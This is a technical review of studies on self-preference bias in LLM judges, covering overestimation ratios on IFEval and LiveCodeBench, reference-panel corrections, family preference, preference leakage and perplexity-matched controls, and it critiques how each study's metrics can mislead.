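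### Comparing a judge's errors on its own and other text

Pombal and colleagues took two benchmarks with checkable answers and turned them into yes-or-no criteria. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", which a program can verify. LiveCodeBench has programming problems with hidden tests. Each test became one criterion, so the judge had to read the code and decide whether it would pass. After exclusions, 177 problems and 5,685 tests remained. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each wrote answers and judged the answers from all twelve.

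For each judge and generator, the study calculated how often the judge wrongly marked a criterion as met when the generator had failed it. It then divided each judge's rate on its own text by that judge's average rate on text by unrelated models.

$$\text{overestimation ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

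A judge that is equally lenient towards all models gets a ratio of 1. The denominator excludes other models from the judge's own family, because including them would make a judge that favours its family look less biased towards itself.

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, most only slightly, and only those of Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30) were clearly distinguishable from 1. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but it had failed just 32 instructions and wrongly judged that it had passed 7 of them, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

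The differences were much larger on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 (38%) of the 337 tests that its own code had failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' failures.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
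| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

The ratio is easy to misread alone because it also depends on how often a judge passes other models' failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the same share of its own failures as GPT-5 did, but its ratio is less than a tenth as large because it also passed many failures by other models. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it judges other models' code very accurately. If it had wrongly passed 3.8% of their failures instead of 1.9%, its ratio would have halved without any change in how it treated its own code.

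A model with a lower ratio can gain more on a leaderboard if it failed more tests. GPT-5 failed so few that its extra leniency towards its own code, beyond its leniency towards others' code, raises its pass rate by only about 2 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick has a ratio of 1.3 but failed 2,095 tests, so the same calculation gives about 7 points.

A low ratio can be misleading too, because a very lenient judge that favours its own output can still have a ratio near 1. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 95.8% of the instructions that unrelated models had failed, so its ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own failures.

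The distinction between ratios and rates also helps explain an apparent conflict over whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned on IFEval and found that more reasoning did not lower the ratio. Claude's ratio was 0.98 at the default setting and 1.56 at low reasoning effort, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that reasoning reduces harmful self-preference, but it measured how often judges favoured their own wrong answers, without a comparison to other text. These results can both be true, because if reasoning cut a judge's rate of wrong passes from 40% to 20% on its own text and from 40% to 10% on other models' text, the harmful rate would halve and the ratio would double.

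Pombal and colleagues also had the open models judge IFEval answers in other formats, and self-preference was considerably worse in pairwise comparison than in rubric grading or direct scoring. Rates of harmful self-preference from pairwise studies may therefore not apply to rubric grading.

### Are strong models' mistakes harder to spot?

GPT-5 may have wrongly passed its own code because its mistakes are subtle. A weak model's program might crash on the first input, while GPT-5's might fail only on an unusual one. Pombal and colleagues found good evidence that stronger models' mistakes are harder to judge. They measured the difficulty of judging each program by the average accuracy of all twelve judges on it. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests belonged to programs with an average accuracy below 70%, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B. Across the twelve generators, those with higher pass rates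 tended to make mistakes that were harder to judge (the rank correlation between pass rate and the judges' accuracy was −0.71).

They then checked whether this could explain the ratio. When they compared only programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two hardest groups with enough data and 7 in the next. In a stricter check, they paired GPT-5 with one other strong generator at a time and kept only the tests that both had failed.

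| Other generator | Tests both failed | GPT-5's ratio on those tests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 221 | 7.1 | 3.9 to 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 209 | 5.5 | 3.1 to 12.8 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 247 | 12.3 | 6.5 to 39.0 |

Even on identical tests, GPT-5 accepted its own failing code about 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's. Test difficulty can't explain this gap, but the subtlety of the bugs might, because one program can fail a test through an obvious error while another fails the same test through a hidden one.

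The intervals are also probably too narrow. They come from resampling individual tests as if they were independent, but a problem has 32 tests on average, and a judge that misreads a program may get many of its tests wrong. GPT-5 could have produced all 337 of its failures by failing every test on just eleven problems. The published counts don't show how many programs the 128 wrong passes came from.

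If GPT-5 misreads a problem and writes code for the wrong task, it may also misread the problem the same way when judging, and so mark the code correct. The joint-failure check can't rule this out, since GPT-oss-120B or Claude may have failed the same test for a different reason.

GPT-oss-120B's verdicts make this explanation more plausible. Its ratio was 8.95 for code by GPT-5, the only other OpenAI model in the study, and 5.97 for its own code. It wrongly passed about 30% of GPT-5's failing code and 20% of its own. A judge that favoured code because it had written it should be more lenient towards its own code than towards GPT-5's. Shared blind spots would produce this result, but so would a preference for code from the same model family combined with subtler bugs in GPT-5's code.

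When GPT-5 and the largest judges from four other families decided by majority vote, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.2 to 4.2. A wrong pass needed at least three of the five votes, so at least two judges from other developers must also have missed GPT-5's bugs each time. But the ratio fell by almost four-fifths, so most of the excess was specific to GPT-5 as a judge.

This is still the strongest evidence that a judge can treat its own text differently when the correct verdict is beyond dispute. It doesn't identify the cause, which could be familiarity, self-recognition or a repeated misunderstanding. When Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar perplexity for the open models, some self-preference on LiveCodeBench remained.

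### Other models as the reference

Most text that LLM judges grade has no answer key, but other models can cheaply supply reference verdicts. *Beyond the Surface*, by a separate group (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 for this. The judges under test came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, so none of the reference models graded its own text. The only possible close relatives were Google's Gemini and Gemma.

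The DBG score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer minus the share in which the panel picks it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's in 52.3% of pairs, while the panel preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%. By this measure, Qwen showed no self-preference (its DBG score is −2.2 points), even though it chose its own answers more than half the time.

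The score is based on a simple model of how judges choose. Let $\delta$ be how much better the judge's own answer is, $b$ the extra credit the judge gives it, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

$$\text{DBG} = \sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)$$

However, the same bias can produce different scores. If $b$ is 0.5 and the answers are equally good, the judge picks its own 62% of the time instead of 50%, so the score is 12 points. If its own answer is much better, with $\delta$ at 3, the same bias raises the rate only from 95% to 97%. DBG scores are therefore hard to compare between pairs with different quality gaps.

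The study used 500 examples from each of three datasets, covering general instructions, German-to-English translation and truthfulness. On general instructions, larger models had bias scores closer to zero. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.6 points when paired with its 70-billion-parameter counterpart, which scored 0.4. When paired with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased judges.

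But a judge that can't tell good answers from bad will also get a high DBG score if its own answers are poor. Llama-3.1-8B picked its own answers in 49.5% of pairs, almost the same as if it had chosen at random, while the panel picked them in 27.9%. A judge that chose at random and whose answers should win 8% of the time would score 42 points, about what the smallest Qwen model got. The trend with size may therefore mostly reflect differences in competence.

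This also helps to explain why the two groups named Chen report opposite trends. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* counts a judge as preferring its own answer only if it picks that answer in both orders. A judge choosing at random would do so in a quarter of pairs, giving a harmful rate of 25%. Random judging therefore scores fairly low on that study's measure, but high on the DBG score if the judge is a weak generator.

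Chen and colleagues also asked whether post-training makes self-preference worse, by pairing base models with the assistants built from them. Subtracting the panel's rates from the judges' gives these scores for general instructions.

| Model | Base version's DBG score | Assistant version's DBG score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −10.7 | −4.4 |
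| Llama-3.1-70B | −4.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −12.8 | −11.2 |

They conclude that assistants are no more biased than base models, citing the result for Llama-3.1-8B. But the assistant has the higher score in three of the five pairs, and three base models preferred the assistant's answers even more than the panel did. Post-training has no consistent effect in either direction across these pairs. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B also scored above zero against Qwen and Gemma base models, so post-training isn't necessary for a positive score, though the objection about competence applies to that result too.

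Incompetent judges are less likely to distort the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, because it accounts for how closely each judge's scores match the reference scores. If a judge scored at random, its scores would be unrelated to the reference scores, and the regression would find no bonus for the judge's own text.

When they replaced the human scores with model scores, they removed one model family's texts and verdicts from the data and used that family's average ratings as the reference for the remaining texts. For example, Claude models could supply the reference for GPT models without grading any text by Claude. The results stayed much the same. With human references, the bonus for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was largest for logical correctness, and most judges showed more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries.

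### Pairs of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* uses reference judges to select the pairs instead of correcting the verdicts afterwards. Twenty models answered 100 questions. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each answer from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.25, on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers averaged these scores and treated two answers to the same question as equally good if their averages differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around a dirty showerhead, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

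Each of the twenty models then judged pairs containing its own answer, in both orders. The researchers counted a self-preference only if the model picked its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model picked a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, 0.307, picking its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, picking its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models had clearly positive scores, nine had clearly negative ones, and three were too close to zero to tell. If the pairs really are equal, many recent models favour other models' answers over their own.

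The baseline can't remove preferences for length or style, although the researchers argue that it does. It includes every pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one. If the judge sticks to its choice in both orders, exactly one of the two cases counts. The baseline is therefore half the judge's consistency rate, whatever the judge prefers. Suppose a judge prefers numbered lists and usually writes them. It will pick its own answers more often, but the baseline will stay the same, so the whole difference will count as self-preference. The same is true of a judge that prefers predictable text.

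The paired answers may not be very equal in quality, either. The two reference judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the permitted gap. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, three human experts grouped answers of similar quality, and the automatic method agreed with them on 79.8% of pairs. The study's main conclusions also held when the permitted gap was varied from 0 to 0.75 points. This suggests that the conclusions don't depend on the choice of gap, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since any error shared by both reference judges would affect the pairs at every gap.

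### Biases that a panel may share

Subtracting a panel's verdict removes whatever the panel and the judge have in common, including bias. If a judge picks its own answers 10 percentage points too often because they are predictable, and the panel picks them 8 points too often for the same reason, the DBG score will be 2. This can happen even if the panel excludes the judge and related models, because many models are trained on overlapping data or on one another's output and so may have similar preferences.

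Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges from different developers make the same errors. They looked at criteria that every generator had failed. The correct verdict was therefore always "not met", and judges could agree beyond chance only by wrongly passing the same cases. The largest judges from five model families agreed beyond chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench, though the IFEval figure comes from only 60 cases. A majority vote cancels errors that judges make independently, but not these shared ones.

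A panel's errors can also make an unbiased judge look biased. If GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro overrate Claude's answers, the answers they rate as equal to Claude's will tend to be better. Claude would be right to prefer those answers, and its score of −0.229 would partly reflect the panel's error.

Comparing the panel with people is a useful but limited check. In *Beyond the Surface*, the panel and human annotators produced win rates within three percentage points of each other for all three pairs of models tested, but agreed on only 74% of individual comparisons. Errors in individual verdicts can cancel out in a win rate, which the DBG score uses. Checking the panel against people also cannot reveal preferences that people and models share.

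## Studies that change the author or the judge

A judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to grade answers to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tests this explanation by changing the author of the wrong answer while keeping the question, the judge and the rival answer the same.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

One test uses a question that the judge got wrong and a rival got right. It measures the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the rival's, averaged over both orders of the two answers. It then replaces the judge's answer with one from another model that also got the question wrong, and measures the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the rival's. The result is the difference between the two probabilities.

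$$\text{excess} = P(\text{vote for own wrong answer}) - P(\text{vote for replacement})$$

A judge that was only guessing should vote for the replacement about as often as for its own answer, so the excess should be near zero. When several models failed the same question, the researchers averaged the votes for those models' answers. On tasks without an answer key, an answer counted as wrong if reference judges ranked it below the rival's.

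These are some of the results. The replacement column follows from the other two.

| Judge and task | Votes for own wrong answer | Votes for replacement | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, reading comprehension | 35.3% | 28.8% | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, factual questions | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 |
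| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |

The reading test, QuALITY, asks multiple-choice questions about long passages. Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, but it also voted for other models' wrong answers 28.8% of the time, so its bias is smaller than the first figure suggests. Llama 3.1 8B favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. But Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior answers twice as often as the other models' answers that replaced them, which is hard to explain as guessing.

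The result is especially clear for Qwen2.5-32B. It did no better than chance when comparing a right answer with another model's wrong one, but when the wrong answer was its own, it chose that answer about two-thirds of the time. The maths result for Qwen2.5-72B is less reliable because it rests on only 20 cases.

### What the 89.6% figure means

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applies its control to nine datasets and 16 models and summarises the outcome with one number, 89.6%, but its abstract and introduction define that number in incompatible ways. According to the abstract, 51% of earlier findings remain statistically significant, and these account for 89.6% of the total self-preference. According to the introduction, 89.6% is the average share of self-preference that the judges' uncertainty explains. The lay summary on the conference website gives a third version, in which 89.6%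 of reported instances show no sign of true self-preference.

In the main results table, the excess is significantly above zero in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset (52%), so the lay summary can't be right. The abstract's version doesn't fit either, because those 28 combinations account for only about 54% of the original self-preference when every combination counts equally.

The introduction's version comes closest. Llama 4 Scout's drop from 35.3% to an excess of 6.5 points is an 82% reduction. Averaging such reductions over the table gives 89.6% without the four results on news summaries and 93.5% with them. Across the 50 results without news summaries, judges voted for their own wrong answers about 39% of the time and for replacements about 34% of the time, an average excess of about 5 points.

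This average hides a lot of variation. The excess was zero or negative in 21 combinations and at least 10 points in 12, nine of which involved Qwen2.5 models. On factual questions it rose steadily with the size of the Qwen model:

| Qwen2.5 model | Excess on factual questions (points) |
|---|---|
| 3B | 2.8 |
| 7B | 10.3 |
| 14B | 12.9 |
| 32B | 17.1 |
| 72B | 19.3 |

The claim that stronger models favour their own wrong answers more therefore still holds under the control in at least one model line. In Pombal and colleagues' joint-failure check, GPT-5 passed its own failing code far more often than other models' code on identical tests, which is further evidence that this objection does not explain all of the bias.

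The control also doesn't justify the word "uncertainty". Subtracting the votes for replacements removes everything that makes a judge accept a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it, including confident misconceptions as well as guessing. As separate evidence about uncertainty, the researchers measured the entropy of the votes, which is highest when a judge is split 50–50 and zero when it is certain. Entropy on failed questions was similar whether the judge was grading its own answer or a replacement. But similar entropy is compatible with a large self-preference. A judge that votes for its own answer with probability 0.7 and for the replacement with probability 0.3 has an entropy of 0.88 bits in both cases.

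The researchers also repeated the test with judges that reasoned step by step before voting. They found limited evidence that reasoning helps, though their table is more encouraging. The excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 comparisons, including all five on factual questions, where Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 23.3 points to 9.7. The exceptions were mostly in maths, where Qwen2.5-14B's rose from −2.8 to 18.4. After reasoning, four of the five judges voted more often for their own wrong answers to factual questions, but they also voted more often for the replacements. The comparison is rough because the runs with reasoning included many more failed questions.

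### Are the two wrong answers equally bad?

Two wrong answers to a maths problem can differ in quality, since one may contain a slip in the last line while the other is nonsense from the start. The mismatch can be worse on open-ended tasks. Suppose the judge's own answer deserves 3 out of 10, the replacement 6 and the rival 7. The method treats the first two as equivalent because both lose to the rival. A fair judge might vote for the replacement 40% of the time and for its own answer 5% of the time. The excess would then be −35 points, which would look like a bias against itself.

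This may have happened with news summaries. GPT-4's excess there was −17.8 points on one dataset and −22.8 on the other. The replacements for its summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4. GPT-5 had ranked these replacements below the rival summaries, but they may still have been better than GPT-4's. The negative scores are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 has no self-preference.

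The researchers checked that their replacements did not systematically come from models much stronger or weaker than the judges. The judges' win rates against rivals correlated at 0.85 with those of the models that supplied the replacements. The researchers also tried using only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy, and then only replacements that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge.

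The check with identical final answers is more informative, because a judge that repeats its mistake when grading should accept both solutions. Averaged over maths, facts and code, Qwen2.5-32B still had an excess of 11.8 points and Llama 3.3 70B had one of 13.5, so both models favoured something about their own solutions other than the final answer.

However, this check's numbers don't fit the main results well. With all replacements included, Gemma 2 27B's average is −6.8 points, although its excess is positive on all three tasks in the main table. The check reasonably supports the pattern for the large Qwen models, but not any exact figure.

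None of these checks compares the answers' perplexity. The judge's own answer will usually be more predictable to it than the replacement is, so the excess may be partly or wholly a preference for familiar text. The control can also hide such a preference. If the replacement comes from a similar chatbot, it may be nearly as familiar to the judge as its own answer, and the control will subtract the votes it wins through familiarity as if they were mistakes. Leaving out replacements from the judge's own family made little difference, but models from other families can also write in a familiar style.

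### Adding an outside judge

Another way to separate merit from favouritism is to keep both texts and change the judge. Suppose a judge scores its own answer 8 and a rival's 6, and an outside judge scores the same answers 7.5 and 6.5. Both judges prefer the same answer, so some of the preference is probably deserved. The excess is the difference between the first judge's 2-point gap and the outside judge's 1-point gap, which is 1 point.

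$$\text{excess} = (8 - 6) - (7.5 - 6.5) = 1$$

General leniency cancels out, but differences in how widely judges spread their scores do not. In this example, both judges' scores average 7, but the first judge places each answer twice as far from 7 as the outside judge does. If it does this with all texts, the 1-point excess would appear even without favouritism. Researchers can test this by having both judges grade two answers by unrelated models and checking whether the gap between the first judge's scores is again twice as large.

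A single outside judge also isn't enough to show which judge is biased. The outside judge may favour the rival's answer if it wrote that answer or is related to the model that did. Using several outside judges helps, as in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the study of medical answers.

### Four families judge the same answers

*Who Judges Matters* uses this design to measure family preference. Its judges and generators are a large and a small model from each of four families released in 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges graded text by the other model in their own family and by the other families, but never their own text. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared text from all six pairs of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts.

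The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders. An answer scores one point if the judge picks it both times, and each answer scores half a point if the judge's choice changes with the order. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gives that family's answers.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
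| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Every family's answers got more support from its own judge than from the other judges, by an average of 6.7 points. This comparison holds the answers constant, so it isn't affected by Qwen's answers being the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

A more obvious calculation compares how much each judge supports its own family with how much it supports the others. This gives Qwen a bias of 16.0 points and Yi one of −0.4, which makes Qwen look the most biased and Yi look impartial, although the two judges actually favour their own families about equally. Across the four families, this score correlated at 0.95 with how good the answers were.

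The averages in the table still overstate how much each judge favours its own family, because the other three judges aren't neutral. When the Gemma judge compares a Gemma answer with a Qwen answer, any favour it shows to Gemma lowers Qwen's support. Suppose every judge raises its own family's support by $g$. Each judge then lowers every other family's support by $g/3$, because only one in three of that other family's pairings is against the judge's own family.

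$$\text{difference} = g - \left(-\frac{g}{3}\right) = \frac{4g}{3}$$

A difference of 6.7 points therefore implies that each judge adds about 5 points to its own family's support.

Quality might still explain some of this if judges are better at recognising the merits of answers from models in their own family. Two human annotators agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 pairs. Adding their verdicts to a regression on the usable pairs barely changed the family effect (the coefficient went from 0.370 to 0.382). But because the annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs, their verdicts could easily miss small differences in quality.

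Familiarity explains more of the family effect. The judges' average log probability per token was −0.69 for text by related models and −1.38 for other text, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Adding the difference in log probability to the regression reduced the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which was still statistically significant.

The 61% is not the share of the bias that familiarity causes. Coefficients in this kind of regression can change for purely mathematical reasons when a variable is added, and text by related models may be both more predictable to a judge and closer to its standards of quality. The researchers also measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer. To show that predictability changes the verdicts, an experiment would have to vary it while holding quality fixed.

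These judges changed their choice when the order of the answers was swapped in 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. A judge with a stable preference that it expresses correctly with probability $p$ will contradict itself with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%, so Gemma must have been following the order of the answers much of the time. Averaging over both orders turns these pairs into ties, which prevents them from creating a false family preference but also erases any real one. Where judges were consistent, the average difference was 21.1 points, but that subset depends much more on the Qwen judge.

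The result doesn't depend on a single model family, although removing the Qwen judge cut the average from 6.7 to 3.7 points. A panel in which one judge was related to one of the candidates reached a different outcome from the full four-judge panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

### Small samples and a taste for formatting

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, set up a similar exchange among newer models. The original pairs each had one answer by Gemini 2.5 Pro and one by Claude Sonnet 4. They couldn't measure self-preference in GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, since neither had written any of the answers. Soumik then added 100 pairs, each with one answer by GPT-4o or Llama and one by Gemini or Claude, with 25 pairs for each combination. The self-preference score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own family's answer minus the share in which it picks the other.

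A judge with no preference that never declared a tie would pick its own answer in about half of the 25 pairs, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. Combining both match-ups reduces the margin to about 14 points, but the sample is still too small to reliably detect an effect the size of the one in *Who Judges Matters*. The score also assumes that the correct verdict is always a tie, although Soumik acknowledges that independently written answers may differ in accuracy or completeness. Soumik reports the individual judges' scores only in the released data.

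The study is more useful for its results on formatting, which show how outside judges can mislead. Soumik had a model write the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. The style score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked markdown minus the share in which it picked prose.

| Judge | Style score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 |
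| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 |

Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro writes an answer in markdown, a rival writes one in prose, and GPT-4o is the outside judge. Gemini will prefer its own answer much more strongly than GPT-4o does, but it would do the same if someone else had written the markdown answer. With Claude as the outside judge, most of this gap would disappear. The measured self-preference can therefore depend on whether the outside judge has the same formatting preferences as the model being tested.

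### Twelve models caption images

Some judges spread their scores more widely than others, which is easier to handle when there are many judges. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) studied twelve multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Each model wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Each model then graded all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, for nearly 1.3 million scores in total.

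Koyama and colleagues averaged these into a grid with a row for each caption writer and a column for each judge. They first rescaled the judges' columns to have the same mean and spread, which removes leniency and the stretching in the example of 8 and 6. They then rescaled the writers' rows the same way, which removes differences in caption quality. A model's own-text score is how many standard deviations its rating of its own captions is above the average judge's rating of them.

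All twelve scores were positive, both with and without reference captions. With references, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. Removing the references lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 2.64 to 1.84 but raised GPT-4o's from 0.55 to 1.08, so the ranking of models depends on whether they grade with references.

All twelve scores are positive, which is good evidence that self-preference is common in this task, but the scores do not measure how large it is. The last step divides by the disagreement among judges, so a tiny difference can produce a high score. If eleven judges rate a model's captions at 0.70 and the model itself rates them at 0.71, its score is $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.32, the highest possible with twelve judges. The score would be the same if the model's own rating were 0.99. InternVL's 3.02 therefore means that its rating of its own captions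 stood out from the other judges' ratings, perhaps by very little.

A single outlier judge can also lower a score. LLaVA-1.5-13B rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low that it inflated the disagreement in that row. Without LLaVA as a judge, Qwen2.5-VL's own-text score rises from 0.49 to 0.93.

One caption shows how hard it is to find the cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges scored this caption below their own averages, but Gemini gave it full marks. It may have favoured its own text, or it may have mistaken the wood for beehives again when grading. Koyama and colleagues suggest that judges favour captions because they find them likely, but did not measure perplexity.

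They also found signs that models favour others from the same family. Among the four models built on Qwen language models, nine of the twelve ratings of one another's captions were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-NeXT's developers had reused a component of LLaVA-1.5 and some of its training data, so LLaVA-1.5 may have given LLaVA-NeXT's captions higher ratings for features that resulted from this reuse.

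### Training on a judge's answers

Models can inherit such habits from a judge outside their own family, because developers often train new models on answers written by stronger ones. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the resulting bias, in which a judge overrates a "student" model because the student learned from text written by the judge itself, by another model in the judge's family, or by a model that was developed from the judge or that the judge was developed from.

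Li and colleagues gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and used each model's answers to train separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B. They used the base versions of both so that the student models wouldn't already have another assistant's traits. The three teacher models then judged their students against one another on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

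The leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same two students, each taught by one of the judges. For each student, it calculates the percentage by which the win rate from the student's own teacher exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates. The score is the average of these two percentages. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate over Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above average, so the leakage score is 20%.

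| Teachers who also judge | Score with Mistral-7B students | Score with Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, so that neither treats its own student differently from the other's, or Gemini may be the only one of the three that strongly favours its student. The score can't distinguish these possibilities because it combines the two judges' preferences and has no reference verdict. A judge with unusual but reasonable standards would produce the same result if its student had learned to meet them.

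The score is also inflated when one student is much stronger than the other. If one judge gives a student a 55% win rate and the other gives it 45%, the score is 10%. If they give it 90% and 80%, they still differ by 10 points, but the score is about 20%, because the weaker student's win rate is 10% under the first judge and twice that under the second.

Even so, these results are hard to explain by strict self-recognition, since the judge wrote none of the text it graded. Li and colleagues also report that judges have trouble recognising their students' answers. They found more leakage when a larger share of the training data came from the judge, and the most leakage in the smallest students. They suggest that a small model mainly learns surface features that recur throughout the data, such as format. That would fit either a preference for familiar text or a shared idea of a good answer,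 and the experiment can't distinguish the two without perplexity measurements.

Preference leakage also makes it harder to choose an outside judge. A judge from another company may still have generated some of the training data for one of the models it grades, and most developers do not disclose enough about their data for anyone to check.

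## How perplexity-matched comparisons are built and what they found

If a judge favours its own text only because that text is predictable to it, the preference should disappear when the other text is equally predictable. To test this, researchers need a perplexity-matched control set, in which the judge's own texts and other authors' texts have similar perplexity under that judge. They can build one from existing texts, without rewriting any to change their perplexity.

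### Measuring the texts

Perplexity should be measured with the judge model itself, because the question is how familiar the text is to that judge. A study with ten judges therefore needs ten measurements for every text, and two texts whose perplexity matches for one judge may not match for another.

The original prompt then goes before the text. The word "Canberra" is surprising on its own but predictable after a question about the capital of Australia. The prompt should be the one the text answers, not the grading instructions, because the aim is to measure how likely the judge would have been to write the same text. This is harder with models that reason at length before answering. An answer that was very likely given the model's reasoning may look unlikely given only the prompt, so a reasoning judge's own text can seem less familiar to it than it is.

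The average should cover only the answer's tokens, so that an oddly worded question doesn't count against the answer. *Fairness or Fluency?* gives a formula for this, called masked perplexity.

$$\text{masked perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_i m_i \log p_i}{\sum_i m_i}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the judge gives to token $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 for the tokens that count and 0 for the rest. Suppose the answer is "It is Canberra" and the judge gives its three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The answer's perplexity is about 2.52, but if only "Canberra" counts, it is 4. In a study of self-preference the whole answer should count, because stock phrases are part of a model's style and may make its text familiar.

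Averaging per token doesn't entirely remove the effect of length, because the hard-to-predict opening tokens weigh less in a long text. Researchers can also match texts on length, or score the same amount of every text. *Who Judges Matters* scored only the first 400 characters of each answer, which ignores everything after roughly the first paragraph.

Length is worth controlling for because it can also correlate with self-preference. Pombal and colleagues sorted each judge's own outputs into four groups by length and calculated an overestimation ratio for each group. This is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failed outputs, divided by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter and 5.32 for the longest. They suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate. If a judge's longest programs also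 have the lowest perplexity, researchers who ignore length could mistake this difficulty for a preference for familiar text.

### Matching and checking the overlap

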